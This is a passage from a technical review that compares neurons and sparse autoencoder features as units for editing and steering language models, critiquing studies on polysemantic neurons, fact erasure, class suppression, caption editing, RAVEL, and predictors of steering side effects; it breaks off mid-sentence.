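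Even so, this experiment resembles real editing more than zeroing neurons one at a time does. It suggests that screening neurons for selectivity helps a little when an editor wants to change one sense and preserve the other. However, the screen depends on sense labels, and an editor would seldom have equivalent labels for other kinds of target.

### Neurons connected to hundreds of features

Ait Hou and Hwa compared two senses of one word at a time, whereas Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, counted how many features each neuron was connected to in GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M. They took the features from existing SAEs and grouped those with similar descriptions, so that a neuron for several breeds of dog would not count as having several meanings. They measured a neuron's polysemanticity as the number of groups it connected to with a strength above 0.2. More than a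 third of the strongly connected neurons were linked to only one or two groups, while some "super-neurons" were linked to more than 500.

They then multiplied each neuron's activation by a number between 0 and 20. Numbers below 1 suppress the neuron, and numbers above 1 amplify it. To measure the result, they calculated how far the model's predictions moved towards the features connected to the neuron. Each feature has a set $T$ of tokens that activate it strongly. If $O(t)$ is the probability that the model gives to token $t$, and $\mathbf{e}_t$ is the vector that represents the token, the score is

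$$c = \sum_t O(t)\,\max_{s\in T}\cos(\mathbf{e}_t,\mathbf{e}_s)$$

The score is high when the likely next tokens resemble those in the feature's set. For example, if the model gives a probability of 0.3 to a token with a similarity of 0.9 to the nearest token in the set, and 0.7 to a token with a similarity of 0.2, the score is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. Gong and colleagues report the relative change in the score when they intervene on the neuron.

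The more polysemantic a neuron was, the more intervening on it generally shifted the output. The exception was masking super-neurons (setting their activations to zero), which had less effect than masking less polysemantic neurons. Amplifying super-neurons often had far greater effects.

The general trend agrees with the simple model of overlapping features, in which changing a neuron alters the readout of every feature that has weight on it. But the score measures a neuron's influence on its connected features without separating the one an editor wants to change from the others, and it leaves out damage to abilities unrelated to those features. Gong and colleagues also didn't adjust the interventions to have equal effects on a target. A polysemantic neuron with twice the influence might need only half the amplification for the same effect on the target, and its side effects at that strength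 could be larger or smaller than those of a monosemantic neuron.

Masking a neuron changes its activation by its own value, while multiplying it by 20 adds 19 times that value, so even a purely linear network would respond 19 times as strongly to amplification. This applies to every neuron, so it doesn't explain why super-neurons rank below other neurons when masked and above them when amplified. Other neurons may carry much of the same information, so that the model loses little when a super-neuron is masked, while amplification may push its signal past thresholds in later layers that its normal activity doesn't reach. A researcher who only masked super-neurons would conclude that they are among the safer neurons to edit, even though amplifying them changes the output more than amplifying almost any other neuron.

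## Sparse autoencoder features compared with neurons

When a layer's neurons mix too many features, researchers can train an SAE on the layer and edit the SAE's latents instead. Several studies have edited both kinds of unit on the same task, and most got better results with SAE features. But the edits usually differ in more than how monosemantic the units are. Replacing a layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction adds its own error, the edits may involve different numbers of units, and researchers often use labels to choose the units.

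### Erasing a fact

In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) removed units from two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, while the models answered factual questions. They measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell relative to its original value. The units were either neurons, which are in the MLP part of each layer, or SAE features. The SAE features came from the MLP, the residual stream just after it, and the residual stream just after the attention layer.

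| Units removed | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features after the MLP | 85% | 84% |
| SAE features of the MLP | 73% | 78% |
| SAE features after attention | 42% | 55% |
| Neurons | 45% | 43% |

The SAE features of the MLP are a fairer comparison with neurons than the residual stream features in the top row, because the residual stream also carries the outputs of all earlier layers. Removing the MLP features lowered the probability by 73 percent in the smaller model, compared with 45 percent for neurons.

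Reconstruction error could explain some of this gap, because Chen and colleagues set the chosen latents to zero and then replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction. Measuring the drop after reconstruction with no latents set to zero would show how much of the gap comes from this error.

The edits also involved different numbers of units, since a single fact often activates 20 or more neurons but fewer SAE features. To allow for this, Chen and colleagues removed units one at a time, starting with the most active. Removing the first post-MLP feature lowered the answer's probability by about 60 percent, roughly three times as much as removing the first neuron. An editor therefore needs to remove fewer features than neurons to get the same effect on the target answer. The edit isn't necessarily cleaner, because a unit that strongly affects one answer may also strongly affect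 others.

Their evidence on side effects comes from FeatureErase, their method for removing private information from a model by editing SAE features. They report that it erased the information more often than existing neuron-based methods, including when they rephrased the question, and did less damage to the model's general abilities. An edit with a larger target effect and smaller side effects is cleaner, so this comparison doesn't require matching the methods on target effect. But the test compares whole editing methods, so the difference in results may not come only from editing features instead of neurons.

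### Suppressing one class and keeping the others

Fereidouni and colleagues measured side effects directly, using the models and SAEs they had scored for separability. The models sorted texts or words into classes, such as four news topics, 14 encyclopedia categories or four parts of speech. For each class, the team tried to stop the model from recognising it while preserving its recognition of the others. They edited the residual stream after the last layer, so their "neurons" are its coordinates. Unlike MLP neurons, these coordinates do not each pass through a nonlinear function, so there is less reason to expect any of them to specialise.

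The crudest edit, full masking, sets the units most active for the target class to zero. The team's own method, Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities (APP), suppresses an activation only to the extent that its value is typical of the target. If $p_i(x)$ is how often a unit takes the value $x$ on class $i$, APP replaces $x$ with

$$\tilde{x} = \Big(1-\frac{p_i(x)}{\sum_m p_m(x)}\Big)\,x$$

Suppose a unit takes the value 5 three times as often on sport as on each of the other three topics. The fraction for sport is then 3/(3+1+1+1), or one half, so suppressing sport would halve the activation to 2.5. APP leaves a value unchanged if it is more than 2.5 standard deviations from the unit's average on the target class. A third method, AURA, reduces each unit's activation by a fixed proportion that depends on how well the unit distinguishes the target class.

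Fereidouni and colleagues scored each edit by subtracting the average drop in accuracy on the other classes from the drop on the target class, and did the same for the model's confidence. With four SAEs and five datasets, this gave 40 comparisons between SAE features and the neurons of Gemma-2-2B for each editing method. SAE features scored higher in 38 comparisons with APP, all 40 with AURA, and 19 with full masking. Fereidouni and colleagues conclude that SAEs allow more precise control, provided that the edit accounts for how activations are distributed.

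However, this score is a difference, like Ait Hou and Hwa's specificity, so it also favours stronger edits. The table gives the percentage-point drops in accuracy for the neurons and for one of the SAEs with about 65,000 latents.

| Classes | Edit | Neurons: target | Neurons: others | SAE: target | SAE: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia categories | APP | 12.6 | 1.3 | 41.1 | 1.2 |
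| News topics | APP | 35.6 | 0.8 | 62.4 | 2.2 |
| Parts of speech | APP | 27.6 | 5.1 | 58.1 | 27.8 |
| Encyclopedia categories | Full masking | 36.4 | 19.4 | 41.3 | 13.8 |
| Parts of speech | Full masking | 71.0 | 59.4 | 67.6 | 67.6 |

For encyclopedia categories, the SAE edits had larger target effects and smaller side effects with both methods. For parts of speech, fully masking SAE latents damaged all four classes equally, while masking neurons did more damage to the target and less to the others. With APP, SAE edits to parts of speech had roughly twice the target effect of neuron edits but more than five times the side effect. The SAE edits still received the higher published score, 30 points to 22.

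SAE features compare less favourably when side effects are measured as the drop on the other classes divided by the drop on the target. Across the five datasets and four SAEs, SAE features had the lower ratio in 11 of 20 comparisons with APP, 19 of 20 with AURA and 9 of 20 with full masking. The ratio may make the SAEs look worse than they are, because their APP edits were larger and side effects can grow faster than target effects. A matched comparison would settle this, and it would be easy to run with APP by multiplying the suppression by an adjustable strength.

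SAEs did better than neurons in nearly every comparison using AURA, but this may simply be because AURA is a poor method for neurons. When applied to neurons, it lowered accuracy on the target by only 3 to 17 points, and on the emotions dataset it damaged the other classes more than the target.

Whether SAE features or neurons are better to edit also depends on which side effects matter. In an 8-billion-parameter version of the model DeepSeek-R1, APP had a lower ratio with SAE features on all five datasets, which makes them the better choice for protecting the other classes. But it raised perplexity on text by 1.3 to 7.1 points with SAE features, compared with 0.03 to 0.27 with neurons, so neurons are better for keeping text fluent. Reconstruction error may contribute to the higher perplexity, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. On parts of speech, AURA raised perplexity by 2.5 points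 with the same SAE and APP raised it by 7.1, so most of APP's increase probably came from the edit.

The experiment also can't measure side effects that spread through later layers, because it edits activations after the last layer. An edit in a middle layer might have such effects.

### Removing an object from a caption

Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) come close to a matched comparison in *DUNE*. They edited LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes images, so that its captions would leave out one object, such as a cake, and still mention everything else. They tested the edits on 2,955 image-object pairs, covering 37 kinds of object.

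To find the relevant units, they asked the model whether the image contained the object and estimated how much each unit pushed the answer towards "yes". They then chose the smallest set of units that accounted for a given share of the total push, from 20 to 100 percent. Finally, they set each chosen unit to zero or to a positive or negative multiple of its maximum activation.

They did this with the original neurons, with four types of SAE, and with their own units, which they call DUNE subunits. DUNE splits a neuron into several parts that add up exactly to the original. It collects the inputs that most strongly activate the neuron and groups them by which units in the previous layer caused the activation. Each group becomes a subunit with its own share of the neuron's incoming weights.

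Suppose a neuron computes $2d + 3v + s$, where $d$ comes from a unit for dogs, $v$ from a unit for violins, and $s$ from a unit that contributes equally to both. DUNE would replace it with one subunit that computes $2d + 0.5s$ and another that computes $3v + 0.5s$. The two subunits sum to the original neuron, so splitting the neuron doesn't change the model's behavior. An editor can then zero the first subunit and keep the response to violins.

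Bağcı and colleagues tried many edit strengths and numbers of units, so edits with similar effects on the target can be compared. Among the settings that removed the target from 45–55 percent of captions, the table shows the one that kept the most other objects for each kind of unit.

| Units edited | Captions without the target | Other objects kept |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 50% | 41% |
| Archetypal SAE | 45% | 46% |
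| Matryoshka SAE | 48% | 60% |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 53% | 60% |
| BatchTopK SAE | 47% | 64% |
| DUNE subunits | 54% | 67% |

Three of the four SAEs kept about 60 percent or more of the other objects, compared with 41 percent for neurons. This is the best evidence in these studies that editing SAE features causes less collateral damage than editing neurons, since a difference in how strongly the edits affected the target can't explain gaps that large. But even the best edits lost about a third of the other objects.

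The SAEs did better only when the editor pushed units past zero, and their advantage disappeared for weaker edits. Setting the neurons that supported the object to zero removed it from 19 percent of captions and kept 78 percent of other objects. The best comparable BatchTopK setting did almost the same, at 18 and 78 percent. Neurons would do slightly better if editors could use only ablation, since setting every supporting latent to zero removed the object from only 10 to 12 percent of captions and kept 78 to 80 percent of other objects.

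Here reconstruction error put the SAEs at a disadvantage. Without any edit, replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction preserved 80 to 95 percent of the other objects in the caption, depending on the SAE, compared with 97 percent for the original neurons. The Archetypal SAE was affected most. Its reconstruction also removed the target from 9 percent of captions, and setting all the supporting latents to zero raised this only to 10 percent. Most of the apparent effect of ablating its latents therefore came from the reconstruction.

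Reconstruction error made SAE features look better in the experiment with facts, because Chen and colleagues measured damage to the target, but worse in the caption experiment, because the measure included damage to everything else. Adding the error back unchanged, as Templeton and colleagues did, would remove this bias in both cases.

DUNE subunits have no reconstruction error, and they improved on neurons by 26 points. This suggests that splitting mixed neurons by what activates them makes edits cleaner, but splitting also gives the editor more units to choose from. Bağcı and colleagues found that random splits of the same neurons were much less monosemantic than DUNE subunits. They did not repeat the caption test with random splits, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement comes from monosemanticity.

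An edit that reduces a caption to nonsense counts as a successful removal because the caption no longer mentions the object. The retention score falls in this case, since the caption also loses the other objects. But that score is based only on the names of labelled objects, so it would not fall if an edit changed the setting, the colours or the number of people.

### Changing a city's country but not its continent

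Some edits replace a fact instead of removing a concept. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an editing method can replace one fact about something without changing related facts. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes. For cities, these include country, continent, language and time zone.

The edit copies unit values from one input to another. To test whether a set of units encodes a city's continent, the experimenter runs the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and records the values of those units, then runs it on "Paris is in the continent of" with the units fixed at the recorded values. The edit succeeds if the model answers "Asia". The cause score is the fraction of edits that succeed.

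The isolation score measures side effects. The experimenter makes the same replacement while the model completes "People in Paris speak". The right answer is still "French", and "Japanese" would mean that the edit had changed the language as well. The overall disentanglement score is the average of the two:

$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Isolation})$$

An edit that does nothing scores 0 for cause and 100 for isolation. Copying all of Tokyo's activations to Paris would score about 100 for cause and 0 for isolation if the two cities shared no attributes. Both edits average about 50, so only the part of an average score above 50 is evidence of selective editing. If the cities share some attributes, copying leaves those unchanged and scores higher for isolation, which raises the baseline above 50.

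The isolation score penalizes even changes that follow logically from the edit. If an edit moves Paris to Japan and the model then places Paris in Asia, the change of continent counts as a failure. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some attributes may not be fully separable in a given model.

When Huang and colleagues compared methods on the language model Llama 2 7B, the best was a version of Distributed Alignment Search (DAS). DAS uses labelled examples to find directions in which replacing the model's values changes a chosen attribute, and the best version also trains those directions to leave other attributes unchanged. Huang and colleagues warn that this test puts a sparse autoencoder (SAE) at a disadvantage, because converting activations to SAE latents and back loses information, while the directions that DAS finds allow an exact conversion.

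Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, used RAVEL to compare neurons with four publicly available SAEs: one from OpenAI, the Bloom SAE and two Apollo SAEs. They kept the 40 cities whose names are a single token and whose country and continent GPT-2 small knew. For each kind of unit, they used labelled pairs of cities to train a mask that selects which units to replace. They used DAS as an upper reference. These are the results, in percent, for changing the country in layer 1, with the share of the model's knowledge about the cities that survived reconstruction alone.

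| Units | Country changed | Continent kept | Average | Knowledge after reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 96 | 46 | 71 | 100 |
| OpenAI SAE | 95 | 51 | 73 | 95 |
| Apollo SAE, second version | 86 | 33 | 59 | 1 |
| Apollo SAE, first version | 84 | 24 | 54 | 67 |
| Bloom SAE | 49 | 36 | 43 | 56 |
| DAS directions | 94 | 93 | 94 | 100 |

Only the OpenAI SAE matched the neurons. In layer 5 it scored 70 and the neurons scored 73, but with about 320 test edits for each target, a difference of two or three points could easily be due to chance. The other three SAEs did worse than the neurons in both layers.

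Reconstruction error explains some of the poor results. The Bloom SAE averaged 43, below the 50 that making no edit would score, and reconstruction alone had erased nearly half of the model's knowledge of the cities. The second Apollo SAE is harder to explain because its edits changed the country 86 percent of the time, although only 1 percent of the model's knowledge reportedly survived reconstruction. But reconstruction error can't explain the gap between the OpenAI SAE and DAS. The OpenAI SAE preserved 95 percent of the knowledge, yet its edits kept the continent right only 51 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for DAS.

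The neurons may not have separated the two facts at all. If 45 percent of the city pairs share a continent, copying the second city's entire activation vector would change the country almost every time and still give the right continent in 45 percent of cases, for an average of about 72 percent. The trained mask replaced 89 percent of the neurons, which is close to copying everything.

The opposite edit, which changes the continent and keeps the country, fits this explanation. The mask replaced only 12 percent of the neurons. The country stayed the same 97 percent of the time, but the continent was right only 48 percent of the time, about what one would expect from changing almost nothing. The OpenAI SAE scored nearly the same, at 97 and 49 percent, so the tie may only mean that neither the SAE nor the neurons could do the task.

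Here too, the number of edited units can make an edit look more selective than it is. To change the country, the OpenAI SAE's mask replaced only 1.5 percent of its latents, compared with 89 percent of the neurons. However, almost 98 percent of the latents were inactive, and the mask replaced about 70 percent of the active ones.

### Directions learned from labels

The success of DAS shows that GPT-2 small stores country and continent along separable directions, so the SAEs' failure isn't due to the network. But it doesn't show that the directions are monosemantic more broadly, because DAS trained them on labelled examples of this exact edit, including what should stay the same, and tested them on new pairings of the same 40 cities. A direction that cleanly changes a city's country could still affect how the model writes about rivers or grammar.

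Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, made a similar comparison on a different task. GPT-2 small had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". The researchers labeled each sentence with the repeated name, the other name, and which of the two comes first. They used these labels to build a supervised dictionary, and compared it with SAEs trained either on sentences of this type or on general web text.

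Each edit was meant to turn the activations for one sentence into those for another that differed in a single attribute, such as a different name in place of "Mary". An edit could subtract dictionary features from the original activations and add others. The evaluation compared the model's behaviour after the edit with its behaviour after a direct swap of the activations. Because the edit changes only the chosen features in the original activations, it avoids the reconstruction error that affected the other studies.

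They also recorded how many features each edit changed and how much of the activation it altered. Without limits on these quantities, the test would be trivial, because an editor who could change any number of features could rebuild the second sentence's activations from almost any dictionary, including a random one.

Makelov and colleagues let the search choose different features for each sentence and did not require the features to be interpretable, so SAEs could do well even if their features didn't match the three attributes. SAEs trained on the task's own sentences and SAEs trained on web text both still gave less control than the supervised dictionary. Editing with the task-trained SAEs required changing fewer features, so an SAE's training data affects how easily its features can be edited.

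They identified two reasons why an SAE may lack the right unit. In feature occlusion, two attributes are present together and the SAE learns only the one with the larger magnitude, even if the difference is slight, so the weaker attribute has no latent to edit. In over-splitting, the SAE spreads an attribute with only two values, such as which name comes first, over many latents with no clear interpretation. Both problems also appeared in small artificial models, so they are probably not specific to this task. The experiment did not include neurons, so it can't show whether the SAEs were better or worse than editing the model directly.

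### Autoencoders with random parts

Even where SAE features do edit well, the reason may not be that training found the network's real features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by training SAEs with some of their parts fixed at random values. They made three versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions are random and never change, while the encoder learns when to activate each latent.
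- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start out random and can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points.
- **Frozen encoder:** random weights determine which inputs activate each latent, and training adjusts only the activation threshold and the decoder.

The constrained SAEs were trained alongside ordinary SAEs on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3 8B. On RAVEL, the editing test, which is also part of SAEBench, the ordinary SAEs scored 0.72 and the constrained ones scored 0.73. The constrained SAEs also came close on the other tests, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for automated interpretability and reconstructing 79% of the variance against 85%.

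How surprising this is depends on which version the figures describe. The Gemma SAEs had 73,728 latents in a space of 2,304 dimensions. A random direction in that space typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with any given feature, and even the best of 73,728 random directions would reach only about 0.1. Training can move a soft-frozen direction much closer to a feature. If a unit vector keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point, its component perpendicular to that starting point has length 0.6, so it can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a feature it did not resemble at first. The headline reconstruction figure is close to the soft-frozen version's, so the editing figure may well describe that version too.

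RAVEL can give such a dictionary a high score because it tests a set of latents chosen with labels. Latents that each point only roughly in the right direction can still combine into an accurate edit, and about 160 are active on each token, so there are many to combine. Makelov and colleagues counted the features in each edit to exclude this situation.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested ordinary SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of SAE reconstructed about 71 percent of the variance. But three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, almost all of them among the most common, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. An SAE that reconstructs activations well may therefore have no unit for a rare feature that someone wants to edit.

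They conclude that current tests can't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. For RAVEL, the near-identical scores support this. Those scores are weaker evidence about monosemanticity itself, because the constrained SAEs had almost the same interpretability scores as the ordinary ones. If the interpretability scores are accurate, the two kinds of SAE were about equally monosemantic, so edits using either should work equally well. If they are inaccurate, the experiment suggests that editing a set of latents can work well even when not every latent represents a single feature.

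However, when Chen and colleagues broke down the MLP's activations into random directions and removed the most active ones, the probability of the correct answer fell by only 3 to 5 percent, compared with 73 to 78 percent for SAE features. The constrained SAEs had two advantages over those random directions. Training had adjusted part of each SAE, and RAVEL used labels to choose which latents to edit. Either advantage could also help SAE features outperform neurons, even if the features were no more monosemantic than the neurons.

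## Whether more monosemantic features or dictionaries edit more cleanly

SAE features and neurons differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of monosemanticity. Comparing features within one SAE avoids most of these differences, because the dictionary, reconstruction error and editing method stay the same. If monosemanticity makes edits cleaner, the more monosemantic features in a dictionary should cause less collateral damage when edited, and dictionaries with more monosemantic features should allow cleaner edits on average.

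The closest experiments each cover only half of this prediction. Two studies measured how widely the effects spread, or how much they varied, when an SAE feature was edited, but did not score the features for monosemanticity. Two others scored whole dictionaries but did not separate side effects from the target effect.

### Predicting how far a steering edit spreads

*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* tests whether properties of a feature known before steering can predict the side effects. The experiment used existing SAEs for GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 300 features from each. Every edit added a feature's decoder direction, at strength 1, to the residual stream at the last token of a short Wikipedia passage. The feature fired strongly on some passages and did not fire on others.

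The first measure is collateral per unit of effect. It uses a fixed panel of frequently active features from a second SAE, between one and four layers later. For each edit, $\Delta u_{ij}$ is the change in later feature $j$ on passage $i$, and $\Delta\boldsymbol{\ell}_i$ is the change in the model's scores for every possible next token:

$$\text{collateral per effect} = \frac{\text{average number of later features with } |\Delta u_{ij}| > 0.05}{\text{average length of } \Delta\boldsymbol{\ell}_i}$$

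If steering moves 12 later features past the threshold and changes the token scores by a vector of length 3.5, the result is about 3.4.

The second measure, stability, is the average cosine similarity (ignoring its sign) between the change in token scores on each passage and the average change over all $n$ passages:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\big|\cos(\Delta\boldsymbol{\ell}_i,\overline{\Delta\boldsymbol{\ell}})\big|$$

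A stability of 1 means that steering always pushes the output along the same line. This makes an edit predictable but not necessarily clean, since it could do the same damage every time.

Some predictors describe the dictionary's geometry, such as the lengths of a feature's encoder and decoder vectors and its decoder crowding. Decoder crowding is the average absolute cosine between the feature's decoder direction and those of its nearest neighbours. Other predictors describe how often and how strongly the feature fires, and which features fire alongside it. The direct-logit predictors describe how the decoder direction would change the token scores if later layers had no effect.

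A linear regression fitted to four fifths of the features predicted how many later features would move for each of the remaining fifth. The table shows the rank correlation between the predicted and measured numbers.

| Predictors | GPT-2 small | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often the feature fires | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Decoder crowding | 0.43 | −0.05 | 0.17 | not given |
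| Features that fire alongside it | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.11 | not given |
| Direct-logit predictors | 0.06 | 0.59 | −0.04 | 0.51 |
| All except activation strength | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.63 |

The number of later features that an edit disturbs is moderately predictable in all four models, but no single property predicts it in every model. The best single predictor in GPT-2 was crowding, with a correlation of 0.466. In Pythia and Llama, it was the size of the direct-logit effect, with correlations of 0.391 and 0.464. In Gemma, the strongest relationship in the study's main comparison was instead between the length of the encoder vector and stability, with a correlation of 0.350.

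These correlations use the raw count of disturbed features, without dividing by the size of the effect. A feature with a larger overall effect will also push more later features past the threshold, so part of the correlation may come from the strength of the edit. This is clearly a concern in Llama, where the direct-logit predictor correlated more strongly with the size of the effect (0.672) than with the count. Some of the relationship remains after dividing by the size of the effect. In Llama, the full set of predictors reached 0.47 for collateral per unit of effect, compared with 0.63 for the raw count.

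### Crowding is not a monosemanticity score

Decoder crowding measures how much a feature's decoder direction overlaps with those of other features, and doesn't depend on what activates the feature. If the eleven "San Francisco" features in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary have similar directions, each one is crowded, even if each has a single narrow meaning. A feature with two unrelated meanings could have a direction far from all the others.

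The GPT-2 result therefore supports only one part of the theoretical argument, that steering disturbs whatever overlaps with the steered direction. It might also count against choosing the purest features. If an SAE splits a broad feature into several narrow ones with similar directions, the narrow ones could be purer but more crowded, so steering them would disturb more of the network. Nobody has measured how closely purity and crowding are related in these dictionaries.

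Overlap doesn't always predict collateral damage either. The sampled features were almost as crowded in Pythia as in GPT-2, with averages of 0.37 and 0.39, yet crowding did not predict the number of disturbed features in Pythia. More crowded features there did have less consistent effects, with a correlation of −0.360 between crowding and stability. Later layers may not respond equally to all overlapping directions, in which case the amount of overlap matters less than which directions overlap.

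The co-activation predictors, which include how many features fire alongside a given feature and how evenly they do so, are the closest to a monosemanticity score, since the Tversky score treats firing alongside varied features as a sign of several meanings. If polysemantic features caused much more collateral damage, these predictors should do reasonably well, but by themselves they reached correlations of only 0.11 to 0.20 in the three models with published figures.

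This is weak evidence against a strong relationship, because a latent with a single meaning can also occur alongside a varied set of other latents. A direct test would add a monosemanticity score for each of the 300 features to the regression and check whether it improves the predictions. This would take little extra work, since the experiment has already measured the side effects.

### Choosing clean features in advance

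The study also tested the predictions on features that the regression had not seen. It ranked these features by a combination of predicted stability and predicted collateral per unit of effect, then compared 25 to 32 features from the clean end of the ranking with an equal number from the messy end. Both groups came from a central range of predicted effect sizes, which makes the test resemble a matched comparison. The final measurements used new passages.

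| Model | Collateral per effect, predicted clean | Collateral per effect, predicted messy | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.49 | 4.01 | −13% | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.209 | 0.281 | −26% | 0.0001 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.433 | 0.450 | −4% | 0.002 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.682 | 0.707 | −4% | 0.62 |

The result for Llama is the most convincing. The two groups had almost identical effects on the output (12.82 and 12.85), so a difference in strength can't explain the gap, and the result remains statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. But it depends on which dictionary is used. With SAEs four times as wide on the same layers, the values were 0.248 and 0.293, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

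The GPT-2 difference is smaller and less certain, and its p-value rises to 0.26 under the strictest correction. The Gemma difference is too small to matter much in practice. The clean group in Gemma also had slightly larger effects on the output, which lowers its ratio.

The Pythia results show why the ratio can mislead. The features predicted to be clean moved more later features than the messy ones did, 25.9 compared with 23.3. Their ratio was lower only because they changed the output more, by 37.6 on average compared with 32.9. The denominator includes unwanted changes in the output as well as wanted ones, so a feature that scrambled the model's predictions could look clean. Fixing a target in advance, such as a set of words that each feature should make more likely, would prevent this.

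The ratio also depends on the strength of the edit. In repeats of the GPT-2 test at several strengths, collateral per unit of effect in the clean group was 0.76 at strength 0.5 and 1.71 at strength 1. One reason is that a later feature counts only if it moves past a threshold. A feature that moves by 0.03 doesn't count, but the same feature does once the edit is twice as strong. At strength 2, the clean and messy groups no longer differed significantly.

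All the edits were small. At strength 1, steering changed GPT-2's predictions by a KL divergence of less than 0.001. Anthropic's demonstrations used several times a feature's maximum activation to get visible results. Features that cause less damage in such small edits may have no advantage at the strengths editors use, as the result at strength 2 suggests.

### One feature, many effects

Someone who removes a feature from a model usually expects the same kind of change on every input. Hoang and colleagues tested whether this holds for SAE features in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, using three types of SAE with about 65,000 latents each. For each feature, they took up to 64 inputs on which it was active. They ran the model twice on each input, once with the SAE's reconstruction of the layer and once with the same reconstruction minus the feature. Because both runs contain the same reconstruction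 error, the difference between their token scores isolates the effect of removing the feature.

They then measured how well a feature's effects on different inputs agreed, using the average cosine between pairs:

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq k}\cos(\Delta_i,\Delta_k)$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the change in token scores on input $i$. The average is close to 1 if the ablation always changes the scores in the same direction. When the average was low, they checked for other patterns, such as effects that point in two opposite directions or stay within a few dimensions.

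Hoang and colleagues compared two groups of features. Value-like features carry a fixed piece of information, such as a city's country. They found these with RAVEL, which tests whether one fact can be replaced without changing others. Pointer-like features support an operation whose content comes from the prompt. The four tasks for these were finding an earlier occurrence of a random string of words and copying the word that followed it, applying invented rules such as "Every storpist is a stopin", looking up a label defined in the prompt, and translation, which also draws on stored knowledge. A feature qualified if it was active on at least 90 percent of the prompts for a task, with a similar requirement for different versions of the task.

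The table combines their counts for the three SAEs. It leaves out 8,750 value-like features that had measurable effects on fewer than eight inputs.

| Pattern of effects across inputs | Value-like (10,632) | Pointer-like (239) |
|---|---|---|
| One shared direction | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| A few dimensions | 19% | 1.3% |
| Two opposite directions, or several distinct ones | 0.2% | 0% |
| Diffuse or high-dimensional | 24% | 31% |
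| No pattern identified | 56% | 67% |

Almost no feature in either group had effects in one shared direction. The main difference between the groups was that the effects stayed within a few dimensions for about a fifth of the value-like features and almost none of the pointer-like ones. The share of value-like features varied with the type of SAE, from 14 percent for the ReLU design to 36 percent for one that keeps a fixed number of latents active.

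Pointer-like features can be important even though their effects are scattered. Removing nine such features together reduced accuracy on the label task from 100 to 18 percent, while removing nine other features with similar activity left it at 94 percent on average.

A feature whose effects vary across prompts need not have side effects. If the aim is to stop the model from copying, a feature that makes a different word less likely on each prompt may be producing the intended effect every time. The average cosine doesn't distinguish this feature from one that damages something different on each prompt. Hoang and colleagues make a stronger argument that a fixed steering direction is unlikely to control operations like copying, because the right change to the output depends on the prompt.

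The value-like group is also less specific than its name suggests. In the ReLU SAE, the selection procedure picked 12,900 of the dictionary's about 65,000 latents. They can't all be dedicated to countries, so many were probably selected because they are loosely connected with cities or happened to help the edit. A stricter selection might find more features with consistent effects. Hoang and colleagues didn't score either group for monosemanticity, so the comparison can't show whether more monosemantic features behave more consistently.

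The depth of the edited layer probably matters as well. In the held-out steering tests of *Pre-Intervention Prediction*, average stability varied far more between models than between clean and messy features:

| Model | Layers after the edit | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1 | 0.80–0.88 |
| GPT-2 small | 4 | 0.54–0.61 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | 0.17–0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 0.21–0.22 |

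An edit has a nearly fixed effect on the output when only one layer remains, but when 13 or more remain, other parts of the prompt can change that effect at many points. The models also differ in size and in their SAEs, so depth may not be the only cause. Still, the near absence of a shared direction in Gemma may be due more to editing a middle layer than to SAE features in general. The same problem could hardly arise in the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied.

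### Ninety dictionaries

Input-based scores have another weakness as predictors of editing. Arad and colleagues found that few SAE features are both input features, which respond to a recognisable pattern in the text, and output features, which change what the model writes in a recognisable way. A dictionary could therefore have many easily described features but few that are useful for steering.

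In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether dictionaries with more interpretable features steer better. They trained 90 SAEs, each with about 16,000 latents, on three language models: Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B. The SAEs covered five designs and six levels of sparsity, from about 50 to about 820 active latents per token.

They measured interpretability with the automated score, using 14 test excerpts per latent, and averaged it over 100 latents in each dictionary. To measure steering, they amplified each of the same 100 latents at six strengths while the model responded to ten instructions. They used five of the instructions to choose the best strength for each latent and the other five to score the latent at that strength.

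They compared the two scores with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of SAE pairs where the more interpretable SAE also steers better, minus the share where it steers worse. Over all 4,005 pairs the correlation was 0.298, so the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs:

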